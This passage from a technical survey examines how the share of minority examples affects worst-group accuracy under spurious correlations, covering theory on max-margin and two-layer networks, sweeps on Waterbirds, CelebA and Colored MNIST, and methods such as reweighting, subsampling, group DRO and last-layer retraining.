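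Even 13.3% isn't a switch, because the max-margin classifier doesn't have to choose one feature. It can give the core value a weight $w$ and the spurious value a weight $u$, and the best combination minimizes

$$(1-p)\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,1-u-wz)^2\big] + p\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,1+u-wz)^2\big],$$

where $z$ is the core value times the label and has mean 1 and variance 1. This function has a single minimum, which moves continuously as $p$ changes. At the 13.3% tie, the classifier gives the two features almost equal weight and gets half of the minority test examples right.

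The table gives the resulting worst-group accuracy, along with that of the best predictor at the same minority fraction.

| Minority fraction | Max-margin classifier | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 84% |
| 30% | 72% | 72% |
| 20% | 61% | 62% |
| 10% | 42% | 46% |
| 5% | 21% | 32% |
| 2% | 2% | 17% |
| 1% | below 0.1% | 10% |

Neither column has a jump. The max-margin curve is close to zero at a minority fraction of 2%, then climbs steeply, by about six points per percentage point up to 5%, four between 5% and 10%, and two between 10% and 20%. This climb can look like a threshold if the measurements are far enough apart. At a minority fraction of 10%, the calculated worst-group error is 58%, close to the roughly 55% that Sagawa and colleagues measured for very large models at equivalent noise levels.

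The best predictor's accuracy also changes smoothly on the synthetic data, even though the core feature alone is wrong in 15.9% of cases. On Colored MNIST with flipped labels, the best predictor instead switches at a threshold. The results differ because the strength of the core evidence varies from point to point in the synthetic data. When minority examples are rare, the best predictor follows the core feature over the spurious attribute if the core value is very high, but not if it is near zero. As the minority fraction rises, it follows the core feature in more of the cases where the two conflict. On Colored MNIST, every legible digit is equally strong evidence for its label, so the best predictor switches from color to digit in all such cases at once.

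### Theorem 1

The main theorem covers all separators, including those that mix the two features. Under its conditions, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds with high probability. The minority fraction must be at most 1 in 2,001, with at least 100 minority examples. The core variance must be at least 1, the spurious feature must be very clear, and there must be enough noise values, with a limit on the size of the noise vectors.

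A minority fraction of 1 in 2,001 is 0.05%, about a hundredth of the fraction in Waterbirds. At 0.05%, Waterbirds would have two minority images. A training set with this fraction and the minimum of 100 minority examples would have more than 200,000 examples in total, more than CelebA's has.

The number 2,001 comes from the proof technique. The norm of the spurious separator limits the share of majority examples that the max-margin classifier can memorize, since memorizing too many would give it a larger norm than the spurious separator. Apart from negligible terms, this limit is $6.81/0.81 \approx 8.4$ times the ratio of minority to majority examples. At a ratio of 1 to 2,000, the limit is 0.42%, just under the 0.5% that the proof uses in the next step. A classifier that memorizes so few majority examples must use the spurious feature to fit the rest, which causes errors on the minority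 groups.

In the simplified case above, worst-group error reaches two thirds at a minority fraction of about 7.5%, 150 times the fraction the theorem requires. The theorem proves that severe failure happens when minority examples are extremely rare, but it does not establish the minority fraction at which severe failure begins.

The second half of the theorem is about a classifier without noise values, which cannot memorize. Its worst-group error is below one quarter at the same minority fraction of 1 in 2,001, given reweighting, unlimited data, a core variance of 1 and a perfectly clear spurious attribute.

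### When the core feature has no noise

Memorization of this kind depends on a noisy core feature, but in many image datasets the object's shape determines the label and classifiers still use the background. To find out why, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied tasks in which the core feature always gives the right label and a linear classifier can use it. The spurious feature in these tasks takes only two values and is independent of the core feature within each class.

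In the simplest example, the core value equals the label and the spurious value is $+B$ or $-B$, so there are only four possible inputs. If all four occur in training, the max-margin classifier gives the spurious value a weight of zero, however rare the minority examples are. If there are no minority examples, its weights on the core and spurious values are in the ratio 1 to $B$, and for $B$ above 1 it misclassifies every minority test example. In that case, worst-group accuracy has a threshold at a minority fraction of zero, because it jumps from 0 to 100% as soon as each minority group has one training example.

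Real classifiers don't behave this way, and Nagarajan and colleagues give two reasons. The first is the geometry of real data. When they fitted max-margin classifiers to digits without colour, the norm grew with the number of training examples, perhaps because larger samples contain more hard cases. Separating a small minority group by shape therefore takes a much smaller norm than separating the whole training set that way. A classifier can keep its norm smaller by using the spurious feature for the majority and the core feature for the few remaining examples.

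Let $\kappa$ be the smallest norm that separates the minority examples using only the core feature, divided by the smallest norm that separates all examples this way. For a spurious feature of size 1, the weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ that the max-margin classifier gives it satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\kappa}\ \le\ w_{\text{sp}}\ \le\ \frac{1}{\kappa} - 1.$$

As minority examples become rarer, $\kappa$ falls towards zero and the lower bound rises towards 1. When the lower bound is close to 1, reversing the spurious feature reduces a margin of about 1 by about 2, so the example is misclassified. As the groups become more equal, $\kappa$ rises and the upper bound falls.

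These bounds are far apart at realistic minority fractions. For example, if the norm grew with the square root of the number of examples, $\kappa$ would be 0.22 at a minority fraction of 5%, and the spurious weight could be anything from 0.05 to 3.5. At 0.1%, the weight would have to be at least 0.64. The bounds change smoothly with $\kappa$, but they neither require nor rule out a jump in the weight itself. In their experiment on two classes of digits with a colour value attached, Nagarajan and colleagues found that accuracy on reversed colours fell progressively as the correlation between colour and class strengthened from none to perfect.

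The bounds also fit the intuition that a weaker spurious feature causes failure only when the minority is smaller. A weaker feature needs a larger weight to have the same effect on the score, so relying on it reduces the norm of the weights less. But the theorem keeps the feature's size fixed.

The second reason is that training stops. Even in the four-point example, where the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature, gradient descent approaches that classifier extremely slowly. At first all examples have about the same loss, and the average update pushes the spurious weight in proportion to $1-2p$, the correlation between the spurious feature and the label. Later updates can remove this weight, but they shrink as the loss falls. After training for a time $t$, the output due to the spurious feature, relative to that due to the core feature, is at most of the order of

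$$\frac{\ln\frac{1-p}{p}}{\ln t}.$$

The numerator is zero when the groups are equal, 2.2 at a minority fraction of 10%, 2.9 at 5%, 4.6 at 1% and 6.9 at 0.1%. For small minority fractions, each halving of the fraction adds about 0.7, so the bound is nearly a straight line when the fraction is plotted on a logarithmic axis. Because of the denominator, longer training lowers the bound only slowly. Halving the bound requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand units to a million.

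To separate this effect from the geometric one, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of the same images, one with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and one with a feature that disagreed. They then repeated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. This lowered the share of disagreeing images but added no new distinct images, so the max-margin classifier stayed the same. Networks trained on the repeated set still relied more on the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced set, for both digits and photographs of objects.

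### A threshold early in training

The first updates also matter in nonlinear networks. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) analysed a wide two-layer network trained by gradient descent on the squared error. They assumed that each input is the sum of a core feature $v_c$, a spurious feature $v_s$ and noise, with all features perpendicular to each other. At the start of training, such a network behaves almost like a linear model, and the output due to each feature grows in proportion to training time.

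With two equally large classes and a minority fraction of $p$ in each, their formulas imply that

$$\frac{\text{output due to the spurious feature}}{\text{output due to the core feature}} \approx (1-2p)\,\frac{\|v_s\|^2}{\|v_c\|^2}.$$

The spurious contribution is therefore proportional to the correlation $1-2p$, so the contribution itself falls steadily, with no sudden change, as the minority fraction $p$ rises. Raising $p$ from 1% to 5% lowers it from 98% to 90% of its maximum, and at 25% it is still half the maximum.

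But a minority example's predicted class depends on which contribution is larger. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, turned this comparison into an explicit condition on the majority fraction. They write $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ for the strengths of the spurious and core features and $\alpha$ for the majority fraction, and prove that the spurious feature dominates early training if

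$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1) > \beta^c, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p < \frac12\left(1-\frac{\beta^c}{\beta^s}\right).$$

Under this condition, for some period after training starts, the expected margin is negative for every minority example and positive for every majority example. The table shows what the condition means for the minority fraction.

| Strength of the spurious feature relative to the core feature | Spurious feature dominates early if the minority fraction is below |
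|---|---|
| 1 or less | never dominates under this condition |
| 1.1 | 4.5% |
| 1.25 | 10% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 45% |

This makes precise the idea that a weaker spurious feature causes failure only when the minority share is smaller. It also shows why no single threshold applies to all datasets. At Waterbirds' 5% minority share, a spurious feature only slightly stronger than the core feature would be enough to cause failure.

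The condition is a threshold in the minority fraction, but only for the early part of training. The theorem doesn't give the length of that period, and its proof uses an approximation in which the network's features hardly change. The theorem is also about expected margins, while actual margins vary between images and between random starting weights, so measured accuracy would probably change gradually near the threshold.

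Yang and colleagues also analysed a slightly later stage, when the initial linear approximation has converged. The result then depends on each feature's noise divided by its size, written $R_s$ for the spurious feature and $R_c$ for the core feature. For a majority example, the core feature contributes at most about $\sqrt2\,R_s/R_c$ to the network's output. If $R_s$ is a tenth of $R_c$, this limit is about 0.14, compared with a target output of 1, so the network predicts majority examples almost entirely from the spurious feature.

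This result assumes that the number of minority examples grows in proportion to $n^{1-\gamma}$ for some positive $\gamma$, so the minority fraction shrinks towards zero as the training set size $n$ grows. The theorem doesn't apply if the fraction stays fixed as the dataset grows, for example at 5%.

### The XOR problem

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed a network through a much longer part of its training. The inputs are lists of $d$ values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ (the exclusive-or, or XOR, function). Neither value alone predicts the label, so the network has to learn how they combine. The third value is the shortcut, which agrees with the label except in a minority fraction $\lambda$ of examples.

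The network has two layers and trains on new examples at every step. It has no fixed training set to memorize, so the failure has a different cause from the one in Sagawa and colleagues' proof.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, for large $d$, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on the majority groups and 0% on the minority groups, even after as many training steps as it would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. The theorem requires an extremely strong correlation, with a minority fraction much smaller than $1/\log d$, so the fraction must shrink to zero as $d$ grows. This condition can't be converted into a percentage for a given dataset because it describes a limit and doesn't specify how many times smaller than $1/\log d$ the fraction must be.

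Training goes through several phases. In a very short first phase, the network's two layers align so that the shortcut pushes the output in the right direction for majority examples. The weights on the shortcut and the XOR feature then both grow exponentially, but the initial push on the XOR feature is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. By the end of this phase, the network predicts almost entirely from the shortcut. All of this also holds at a constant minority fraction.

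The extreme correlation is necessary only for the last and longest phase. By then, majority examples have large margins and contribute little to further updates, so the shortcut's weight grows more slowly. It would stop growing when the network's confidence in the shortcut equals the shortcut's accuracy, for example 95% at a minority fraction of 5%. Above that level, updates from minority examples outweigh those from the majority and the weight shrinks. With a vanishing minority fraction, the network's confidence doesn't reach that level during the training time the theorem covers, so the shortcut keeps growing and suppresses the XOR feature.

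At a larger constant minority fraction, the suppression can weaken. In simulations with 100 input values, several neurons learned the XOR feature after about 500 steps if the minority fraction was large enough, and the network eventually classified both majority and minority examples correctly. Other neurons kept the shortcut. A complete proof for this case is still missing, but LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed an idealized network with a single neuron. If its initial XOR weight is $s_0$, the XOR feature overtakes the shortcut at about

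$$\tau^* = \frac{\ln\!\big(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/s_0\big)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*}, \qquad \gamma^* = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

where $\tau$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With $s_0 = 0.01$, the formula gives the following times.

| Minority fraction | Time until the core feature overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13 |
| 5% | 18 |
| 1% | 59 |
| 0.1% | 404 |

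These times increase smoothly as the minority fraction falls, but a sweep that stops every run at the same time could appear to show a threshold. At time 30, the core feature would have overtaken the shortcut at 5% and 10% but not at 1% or 0.1%, so worst-group accuracy would be high in the first two runs and low in the others. At time 100, the apparent threshold would lie between 0.1% and 1%, and at time 500, worst-group accuracy would be high in all four runs. The times apply to one idealized neuron and are not predictions for an image classifier.

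LaBonte and Muthukumar use "phase transitions" for changes during one training run at a fixed minority fraction. A threshold in the minority fraction is a difference between runs with different fractions. Either can occur without the other. For example, a network may learn the core feature suddenly in every run while the final accuracy changes gradually with the minority fraction. To tell whether a jump in a sweep is only due to training time, researchers would have to train the runs on both sides of the jump for longer and see whether it moves.

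### How few examples can teach a shortcut

In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) found a phase transition as the training data changed, though for a different kind of fraction, the share of images with an added pattern. They added a pattern, such as a small square in a corner or faint random noise, to between zero and several thousand training images from one class and left all other images unchanged. They did this on three datasets, each with 50,000 or 60,000 training images.

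After training, the researchers added the pattern to test images and measured the share of images for which this raised the predicted probability of the chosen class by more than ten percentage points. With the strongest random pattern, this share rose significantly when the number of altered training images went from zero to three, in all six combinations of dataset and class, over five networks each. Three images are 0.005% of a training set of 60,000. Patterns spread over the whole image generally had a stronger effect than small ones in a corner.

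In their theoretical model, the network's behaviour changes sharply as soon as any positive fraction of the examples is altered. The threshold is also zero in Nagarajan and colleagues' four-point example, but there the added examples contradict the shortcut and the classifier stops using it, whereas here they create the shortcut. The pattern appears only in the chosen class, so no training image pairs it with another label.

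A few images are enough to teach the association partly because nothing contradicts it. Learning it also hardly changed accuracy on normal test images, which lack the pattern, because the network still recognised the objects and had learned the pattern as an extra clue. Accuracy fell significantly only when the pattern was added to every image.

A few counterexamples may not be enough to stop a classifier from relying on a shortcut that thousands of images support. In Ghaznavi and colleagues' Waterbirds sweep, the first 17 counterexamples raised worst-group accuracy a good deal, but the classifier still got about half of the worst group wrong.

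## How reweighting, subsampling and last-layer retraining change the curve

Ghaznavi and colleagues also applied last-layer retraining to every network in their Waterbirds and CelebA sweeps. They set aside about a fifth of the images before the main training and drew the group-balanced retraining set from them. After retraining, worst-group accuracy depended much less on the minority fraction. In the table, the gain is the difference from standard training at the same fraction, and the group size is the number of images in the smallest group available for retraining.

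| Minority fraction | Waterbirds: retrained | Waterbirds: gain | Waterbirds: smallest group | CelebA: retrained | CelebA: gain | CelebA: smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 91.6% | 7.2 | 72 | 74.5% | 12.2 | 1,980 |
| 20% | 87.3% | 3.9 | 48 | 77.4% | 15.2 | 1,155 |
| 10% | 88.4% | 12.1 | 19 | 77.2% | 16.1 | 513 |
| 5% | 88.8% | 17.5 | 11 | 76.1% | 18.9 | 243 |
| 1% | 83.8% | 35.1 | 11 | 80.6% | 35.0 | 243 |
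| 0% | 83.3% | 53.0 | 11 | 74.4% | 34.4 | 243 |

Between the top and bottom rows, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell 54 points with standard training and 8 points for the retrained networks. On CelebA, the retrained networks show no trend. Their six values lie within about six points of each other, which is roughly the sampling error of a single value.

The bottom two rows overstate how well the method works with so few counterexamples. A balanced set needs some counterexamples, so for the 1% and 0% versions Ghaznavi and colleagues used retraining images with a minority fraction of 5%. On Waterbirds, the main training of the 0% network included no counterexamples, but the images available for retraining its last layer included 11 waterbirds on land and 33 landbirds on water. Minority images made up 1.6% of the data over both stages, so the curve effectively starts at 1.6% and doesn't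 show how the method performs without counterexamples.

Still, retraining the last layer with those 44 minority images gave a worst-group accuracy of 83.3% on Waterbirds. The power law that fits the standard-training results there predicts about 62% for 44 minority images in the main training set.

Because of the substitution, the retraining groups had the same sizes at minority shares of 5, 1 and 0% on Waterbirds, so the networks differed mainly in the number of counterexamples used to train their features (90, 17 or none). From 5% to 0%, worst-group accuracy fell by 41 points with the original last layer. With a retrained last layer it fell by 5.5 points, which is not far beyond sampling error.

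### What the features contain

A nearly flat curve implies that the features encode the bird even when the classifier relies on the background. Suppose a network has one feature for the bird and one for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. If the last layer gives them weights of 1 and 2, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the network misclassifies it as a landbird. With weights of 1 and 0, the same features give a score of +1, and the network classifies the bird correctly. On this account, the minority fraction affects the last layer's weights more than it affects which features the network learns.

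But the network may have learned these features from ImageNet rather than Waterbirds. In that case, the main training only had to preserve them, which it could do without counterexamples. Fitting a last layer to the original ImageNet network, with no main training, would show how much the main training adds. Repeating the sweep with randomly initialized networks would be a harder test of the method, and the curve might not stay flat.

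Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used last-layer retraining to compare the features that different training procedures produce. On the original Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with group DRO and early stopping. Retraining the last layer of both networks changed these to 91.1% and 90%, respectively. Group DRO had therefore improved how the last layer weighted the features but left their quality about the same. Across four image and two text datasets, no group-robust method beat standard training by more than one or two points after last-layer retraining was applied to both.

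The choice of network and pretraining had a larger effect on feature quality. Networks with higher ordinary test accuracy also tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after retraining, and the relation was roughly linear. Izmailov and colleagues used ConvNeXt, a more recent image network than ResNet-50, and reached worst-group accuracies of 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA with only standard training and a new last layer. The method can therefore exceed the 74 to 81% found in the CelebA sweep.

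Some of the CelebA shortfall may come from the repeated photographs. If Ghaznavi and colleagues duplicated blond men before they split the data, the same photographs could appear in both the main training set and the retraining set at minority fractions of 10% and above. A network's features for a photograph it has fitted don't reliably predict its features for a new one. This might explain why accuracy was no higher with 1,980 blond men for retraining than with 243, but the paper doesn't describe the duplication.

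### A curve that slopes the other way

Last-layer retraining normally requires group labels for the retraining images. Ghaznavi and colleagues' method instead infers the groups from the first network's mistakes. Within each class, it treats misclassified images with a high loss as the minority group and correctly classified images with a low loss as the majority group, then retrains the last layer on equal numbers of each. About 30 images per group were enough on Waterbirds.

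With this method, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.3% at a minority fraction of 0%, 85.3% at 1%, 86.9% at 5%, 86.5% at 10%, 83.8% at 20% and 79.7% at 30%. The lowest figure, at 30%, was almost five points below standard training. Ghaznavi and colleagues explain that when the correlation is weak, a classifier's mistakes are no longer a good sign of group membership. A network that relies on the background misclassifies mostly minority birds. If it relies on the bird instead, it misclassifies birds that are small, hidden or oddly posed, and retraining on those teaches the last layer little about backgrounds. The method therefore works best when the original classifier relies heavily on the background.

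### Why reweighting drops out

In the limit, reweighting makes no difference to a linear model that can separate the training data, so it may not rebalance the last layer as expected. The proof by Sagawa and colleagues relies on this property of linear models.

The reason lies in the shape of the logistic loss. For a large margin $m$, the loss is close to $e^{-m}$. Multiplying it by a weight $a$ gives

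$$a\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln a)},$$

so the weight acts like a reduction of the margin by $\ln a$. On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land weighs 62 times as much as a landbird on land, and $\ln 62$ is about 4.1. If a typical margin is 5, a handicap of 4.1 changes the solution a great deal. But when every training example is on the correct side, the model can always lower its loss by scaling up all its weights, so the margins keep growing. At a margin of 50 the handicap is 8%, and at 500 it is under 1%. The direction of the weight vector, which determines every prediction, ends up where it would have been without reweighting.

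If the model can't separate the data, scaling up its parameters increases the loss on misclassified examples. Training therefore converges to a finite solution, and the group weights influence which errors remain.

The formula also shows why subsampling differs from reweighting. Discarding an example gives it a weight of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no amount of scaling can restore the example's influence. The max-margin classifier then has fewer examples to fit and may point in a different direction. In the simplified linear case worked out earlier, a minority fraction of 10% gave a worst-group accuracy of 42%. Reweighting leaves it at 42% in the limit, while subsampling to equal groups raises it to 84%, provided enough examples remain.

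The argument applies only in limited cases. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that earlier demonstrations of the failure all used losses with exponential tails. With a loss that falls like $m^{-k}$, doubling every margin shrinks every term by the same factor, so the relative weights never fade. The theory is also incomplete for networks with several layers. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) notes that nobody has rigorously proved convergence to the best max-margin solution even for two-layer linear networks. In plain linear models, convergence is exponentially slow, so a real training run may end long before the weights stop mattering.

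Experiments on deep networks nevertheless show the same tendency. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found across several architectures and datasets that weights affected networks early in training but mattered less with each pass over the data, as long as the network could separate the training set. Little of the effect may remain by the end of training. Izmailov and colleagues found that, without early stopping, group reweighting gave worst-group accuracy of about 68% on Waterbirds and 49% on CelebA, compared with 69% and 44% for standard training.

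Last-layer retraining can run into the same problem. ResNet-50 passes 2,048 features to its last layer, and a balanced retraining set with 11 images per group has only 44 images, which a linear classifier can almost certainly separate. Without regularization, group weights on the full retraining set of 959 Waterbirds images would probably lose their effect too. Selecting a balanced subset avoids this. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies loss weighting for last-layer retraining when there are more examples than features and the weights do change the solution.

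### Subsampling

Sagawa and colleagues trained large networks on balanced subsamples and compared them with their best models trained on all the data with reweighting. On CelebA, the subsample contained 3.4% of the training images. A large network trained on it had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best reweighted model, a network too small to fit the training set, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. If the worst group was blond men for both models, the 10.5-point gap is about 19 of 180 test photographs, more than sampling error would normally produce. Large reweighted networks had worst-group errors above 60%.

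The subsample keeps all 1,387 blond men from the full training set but cuts the other photographs from 161,383 to 4,161. For a large network, this greatly improved accuracy on the worst group, so the majority examples were harmful, and the share of minority examples mattered even though their number stayed the same. One weakness of this comparison is that subsampling also raised blond people from 15% to 50% of the training set, and a classifier trained on a higher proportion of blond people will label more people blond, including men.

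There is also evidence that the number of minority examples affects worst-group accuracy. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on random subsets of Waterbirds, which have fewer minority images but keep their share near 5%. Average accuracy remained high even for very small subsets, but worst-group accuracy fell substantially.

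With subsampling, the network always trains on equal groups. Together, these results suggest that worst-group accuracy would then stay nearly flat as the minority fraction falls, until the smallest group becomes too small. With Waterbirds' original class sizes, a minority fraction of 20% leaves about 890 images after subsampling, 5% leaves 224 and 1% leaves 44. The decline at low fractions would come from a lack of data, so a larger dataset would move it to a lower fraction.

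### The cost in average accuracy

Subsampling, which discards 97% of the training data, lowers average accuracy compared with standard training. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists an average accuracy of 95.3% for standard training on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues' subsampled network had 88.9%, although the two figures come from different networks.

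Most of that loss in average accuracy comes from balancing the groups, however, and it also occurs with methods that keep all the data. The small reweighted network had access to every training image and still had a slightly higher average error than the subsampled one. Group DRO, which also uses all the data, showed the same loss in the 2025 comparison. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 91.4%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 93.5%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.9%, and average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.9%.

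Some loss of average accuracy is unavoidable if the average is taken over data in which the shortcut still works, because ignoring the shortcut discards useful information. On CelebA, the group sizes make the trade-off look worse. A gain of 42 points on blond men adds only 0.36 points to the average, so small losses on dark-haired people easily outweigh it. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) found that methods that improved accuracy on blond people in CelebA lowered it on the others, which suggests that the gain came partly from shifting the boundary between the two hair colours.

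Sagawa and colleagues concluded that average accuracy benefits from both a large model and all the data, but improving worst-group accuracy seems to require giving up one of them. Last-layer retraining reduces this tradeoff because only the last layer has to be trained on a balanced sample. In the CelebA sweep, it raised worst-group accuracy by 12 to 35 points and lowered mean accuracy by 0.3 to 1.9 points.

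### Sweeps under reweighting and group DRO

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) measures the curve on Colored MNIST with group DRO and two reweighting methods. Its version of the dataset has ten digits and ten colours. The table gives the average accuracy over the groups of test images whose colour is not the one usually paired with their digit.

| Training | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
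|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 28.2% | 44.8% | 58.1% | 75.2% |
| REPAIR | 57.3% | 68.3% | 73.4% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 57.1% | 69.6% | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Learning from failure | 63.5% | 74.2% | 80.7% | 85.8% |

REPAIR learns a weight for each training image from its colour. Learning from failure needs no colour labels. It trains one network with a loss that favours easy examples, so that this network relies on the shortcut, and a second network on weighted examples. The weight is

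$$\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B+\ell_D},$$

where $\ell_B$ is the first network's loss on the example and $\ell_D$ the second's. A digit with an unusual colour might have a loss of 4 under the first network and 1 under the second, which gives it a weight of 0.8. A digit with the usual colour and losses of 0.05 and 0.2 gets a weight of 0.2.

All three methods flatten the curve only partly. As the minority share fell from 5% to 0.5%, accuracy dropped 47 points with standard training, 26 with group DRO and 22 with learning from failure. Group DRO's gain over standard training grew from 8 points to 29, and none of the curves has an obvious jump. The Waterbirds curve is nearly flat after last-layer retraining, and pretraining may explain the difference, since digit networks usually start from random weights and have to learn shape from the few counterexamples they get. Results also differ between laboratories.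 In the later comparison of logit correction with other methods, learning from failure scored 52.5% at the lowest ratio on a balanced test set, 11 points less than Nam and colleagues measured on theirs.

The two-class curve by Jo and colleagues is even flatter, but their network was pretrained and their method does more than equalize the groups. It can weight images in the same group differently, and it gives less weight to images far from the reference images of their class.

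No comparable sweep under reweighting or group DRO seems to have been published for Waterbirds or CelebA. Bell and colleagues came close, because their difficulty measure $K$ requires a reweighted network at every correlation strength. $K$ rises with the correlation, so the advantage of reweighting grows as counterexamples become rarer, but the reweighted curve could be flat or just fall more slowly than the standard one. In the limit of long training, the two curves should instead coincide. The published values at the original minority fractions can't settle this, because the result depends so strongly on when training ends.

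Group weights can also lower accuracy if the groups leave out some of the shortcuts. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* tested this on Biased MNIST, in which seven properties of the image, such as the digit's colour, the background colour and the texture, each agree with the digit 70% of the time. Standard training reached 42.0% accuracy on a test set without correlations, so a minority share of 30% for each shortcut does not guarantee good accuracy. With groups based on one property at a time, which leaves the other six unbalanced, reweighting reached 30.1% and group DRO 27.2%. On CelebA, which has a single known shortcut, reweighting raised the mean accuracy of the four groups from 80.3% to 87.4%, and group DRO raised it to 88.5%.

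### Which examples remain

Random subsampling within each group treats all minority examples as interchangeable. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested other ways of choosing a coreset, a subset meant to train a network nearly as well as the full dataset. One common approach scores each image by how far a first network's predicted probabilities are from the correct label, then keeps either the hardest or the easiest images. The table shows worst-group accuracy with 40% of the training data.

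| Dataset | Random | Group-balanced | Hardest | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 62.0% | 84.4% | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 83.3% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| CelebA | 58.9% | 71.1% | 38.3% | 79.0% |

The first two rows are consistent with an effect of minority share. Hard images are often counterexamples, so keeping them raises the minority share, while keeping the easy ones removes it. The balanced subset of Waterbirds is not fully balanced because the data contain too few minority images. At most 240 of its roughly 1,918 images (12.5%) can be minority images, compared with about 96 (5%) in a random subset of the same size. The accuracy of 83.3% at 12.5% is a little above what the standard-training sweep by Ghaznavi and colleagues suggests (76.4% at 10% and 83.4% at 20%).

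On CelebA the order was reversed, with the easiest images giving the best worst-group accuracy and the hardest giving the worst. Wrong hair labels could be responsible, because mislabeled photographs appear hard for any network that has learned the task, so a subset of hard images would include more of them. Dharmasiri and colleagues don't isolate the cause.

They isolated the effect of difficulty on Waterbirds by drawing small subsets with identical numbers of images from each group and varying only whether these were the hardest, the easiest or random members of the group. The hardest images gave lower worst-group accuracy than random ones at the same minority share. In subsets of 2% and 5% of the data chosen by difficulty alone, leaving out the hardest 3% improved worst-group accuracy, even though it made the spurious correlation stronger. Worst-group accuracy at a given minority share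 therefore also depends on which minority examples the training set includes, especially when there are only a few dozen.

### When another model supplies the labels

Adding minority examples can reduce accuracy if a biased model labels them. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied a weaker "teacher" network that labels images for a stronger "student". The teacher learns from labeled data with minority fraction $\eta_\ell$, then labels a second set with minority fraction $\eta_u$ for the student to train on. Both networks keep their pretrained features fixed and train only the final classifier, so this resembles last-layer retraining with imperfect labels.

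Their theory covers linear regression. If $\eta_t$ is the minority fraction at test time, the part of the teacher's error that comes from the group imbalance is proportional to $(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2$. For a student whose features represent the groups in a way unrelated to the teacher's, the corresponding part is proportional to

$$(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2,$$

with the same constant. The teacher's predictions are most reliable for the mix of groups it trained on, just as a regression line is most certain near the middle of its data. The student in effect averages those predictions over its own mix, and does best if the two mixes match.

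On a balanced test set, a teacher trained with a minority fraction of 5% has an imbalance term of $0.45^2 = 0.2025$. A student trained on images with the same 5% has a term of zero, while a student trained on balanced images has the same term as the teacher, 0.2025, and so has no advantage over it in this respect. If the teacher was trained on balanced data, the student's term is 0.2025 at a minority fraction of 5% and zero at 50%. The term changes quadratically with the student's minority fraction, so the theory contains no threshold in either direction.

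Experiments on Waterbirds and three other image datasets, averaged over up to ten pairs of pretrained networks, agreed with this. When the teacher was trained on balanced data, the student improved more over the teacher as the minority fraction of the unlabeled images rose, both on average and for the worst group. When the teacher was trained at the dataset's original minority fraction, the student improved on it if the unlabeled images had the same fraction, but the improvement shrank as they became more balanced. Because the teacher was the same along each curve, the smaller improvement means that the student's accuracy fell.

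A natural explanation for the classification results is that a biased teacher mislabels many minority images, and a balanced set contains more of them. Liu, Dong and Lei improved the student by retraining it on the images it was most confident about, with a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with the teacher's labels less severely. When the teacher was biased and the unlabeled set was balanced, this selection removed disproportionately many minority images. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by an average of 21% relative to ordinary training on the teacher's labels, across the two settings in which one set was balanced and the other imbalanced.

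## How model size changes the curve

Reweighting loses its effect on a model that can fit every training example, so it should help small models more than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues tested this in 2020 by varying model size on CelebA and Waterbirds while keeping the original minority fractions.

### Size sweeps under reweighting

On CelebA they trained a ResNet-10, a ten-layer image network, from random weights. They varied its width, the number of channels in its first layers, from 1 to 96. The usual width is 64.

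On Waterbirds, they varied only the size of the classifier. They passed each image through a fixed ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, multiplied the resulting features by a random matrix and set negative values to zero. They fitted a logistic regression to between 1 and 10,000 of these random features. A linear classifier with 10,000 features can fit almost any labeling of 4,795 images.

| Dataset and model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
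|---|---|---|
| CelebA, width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, overparameterized | 0% | above 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, overparameterized | 0% | 42.4% at best |

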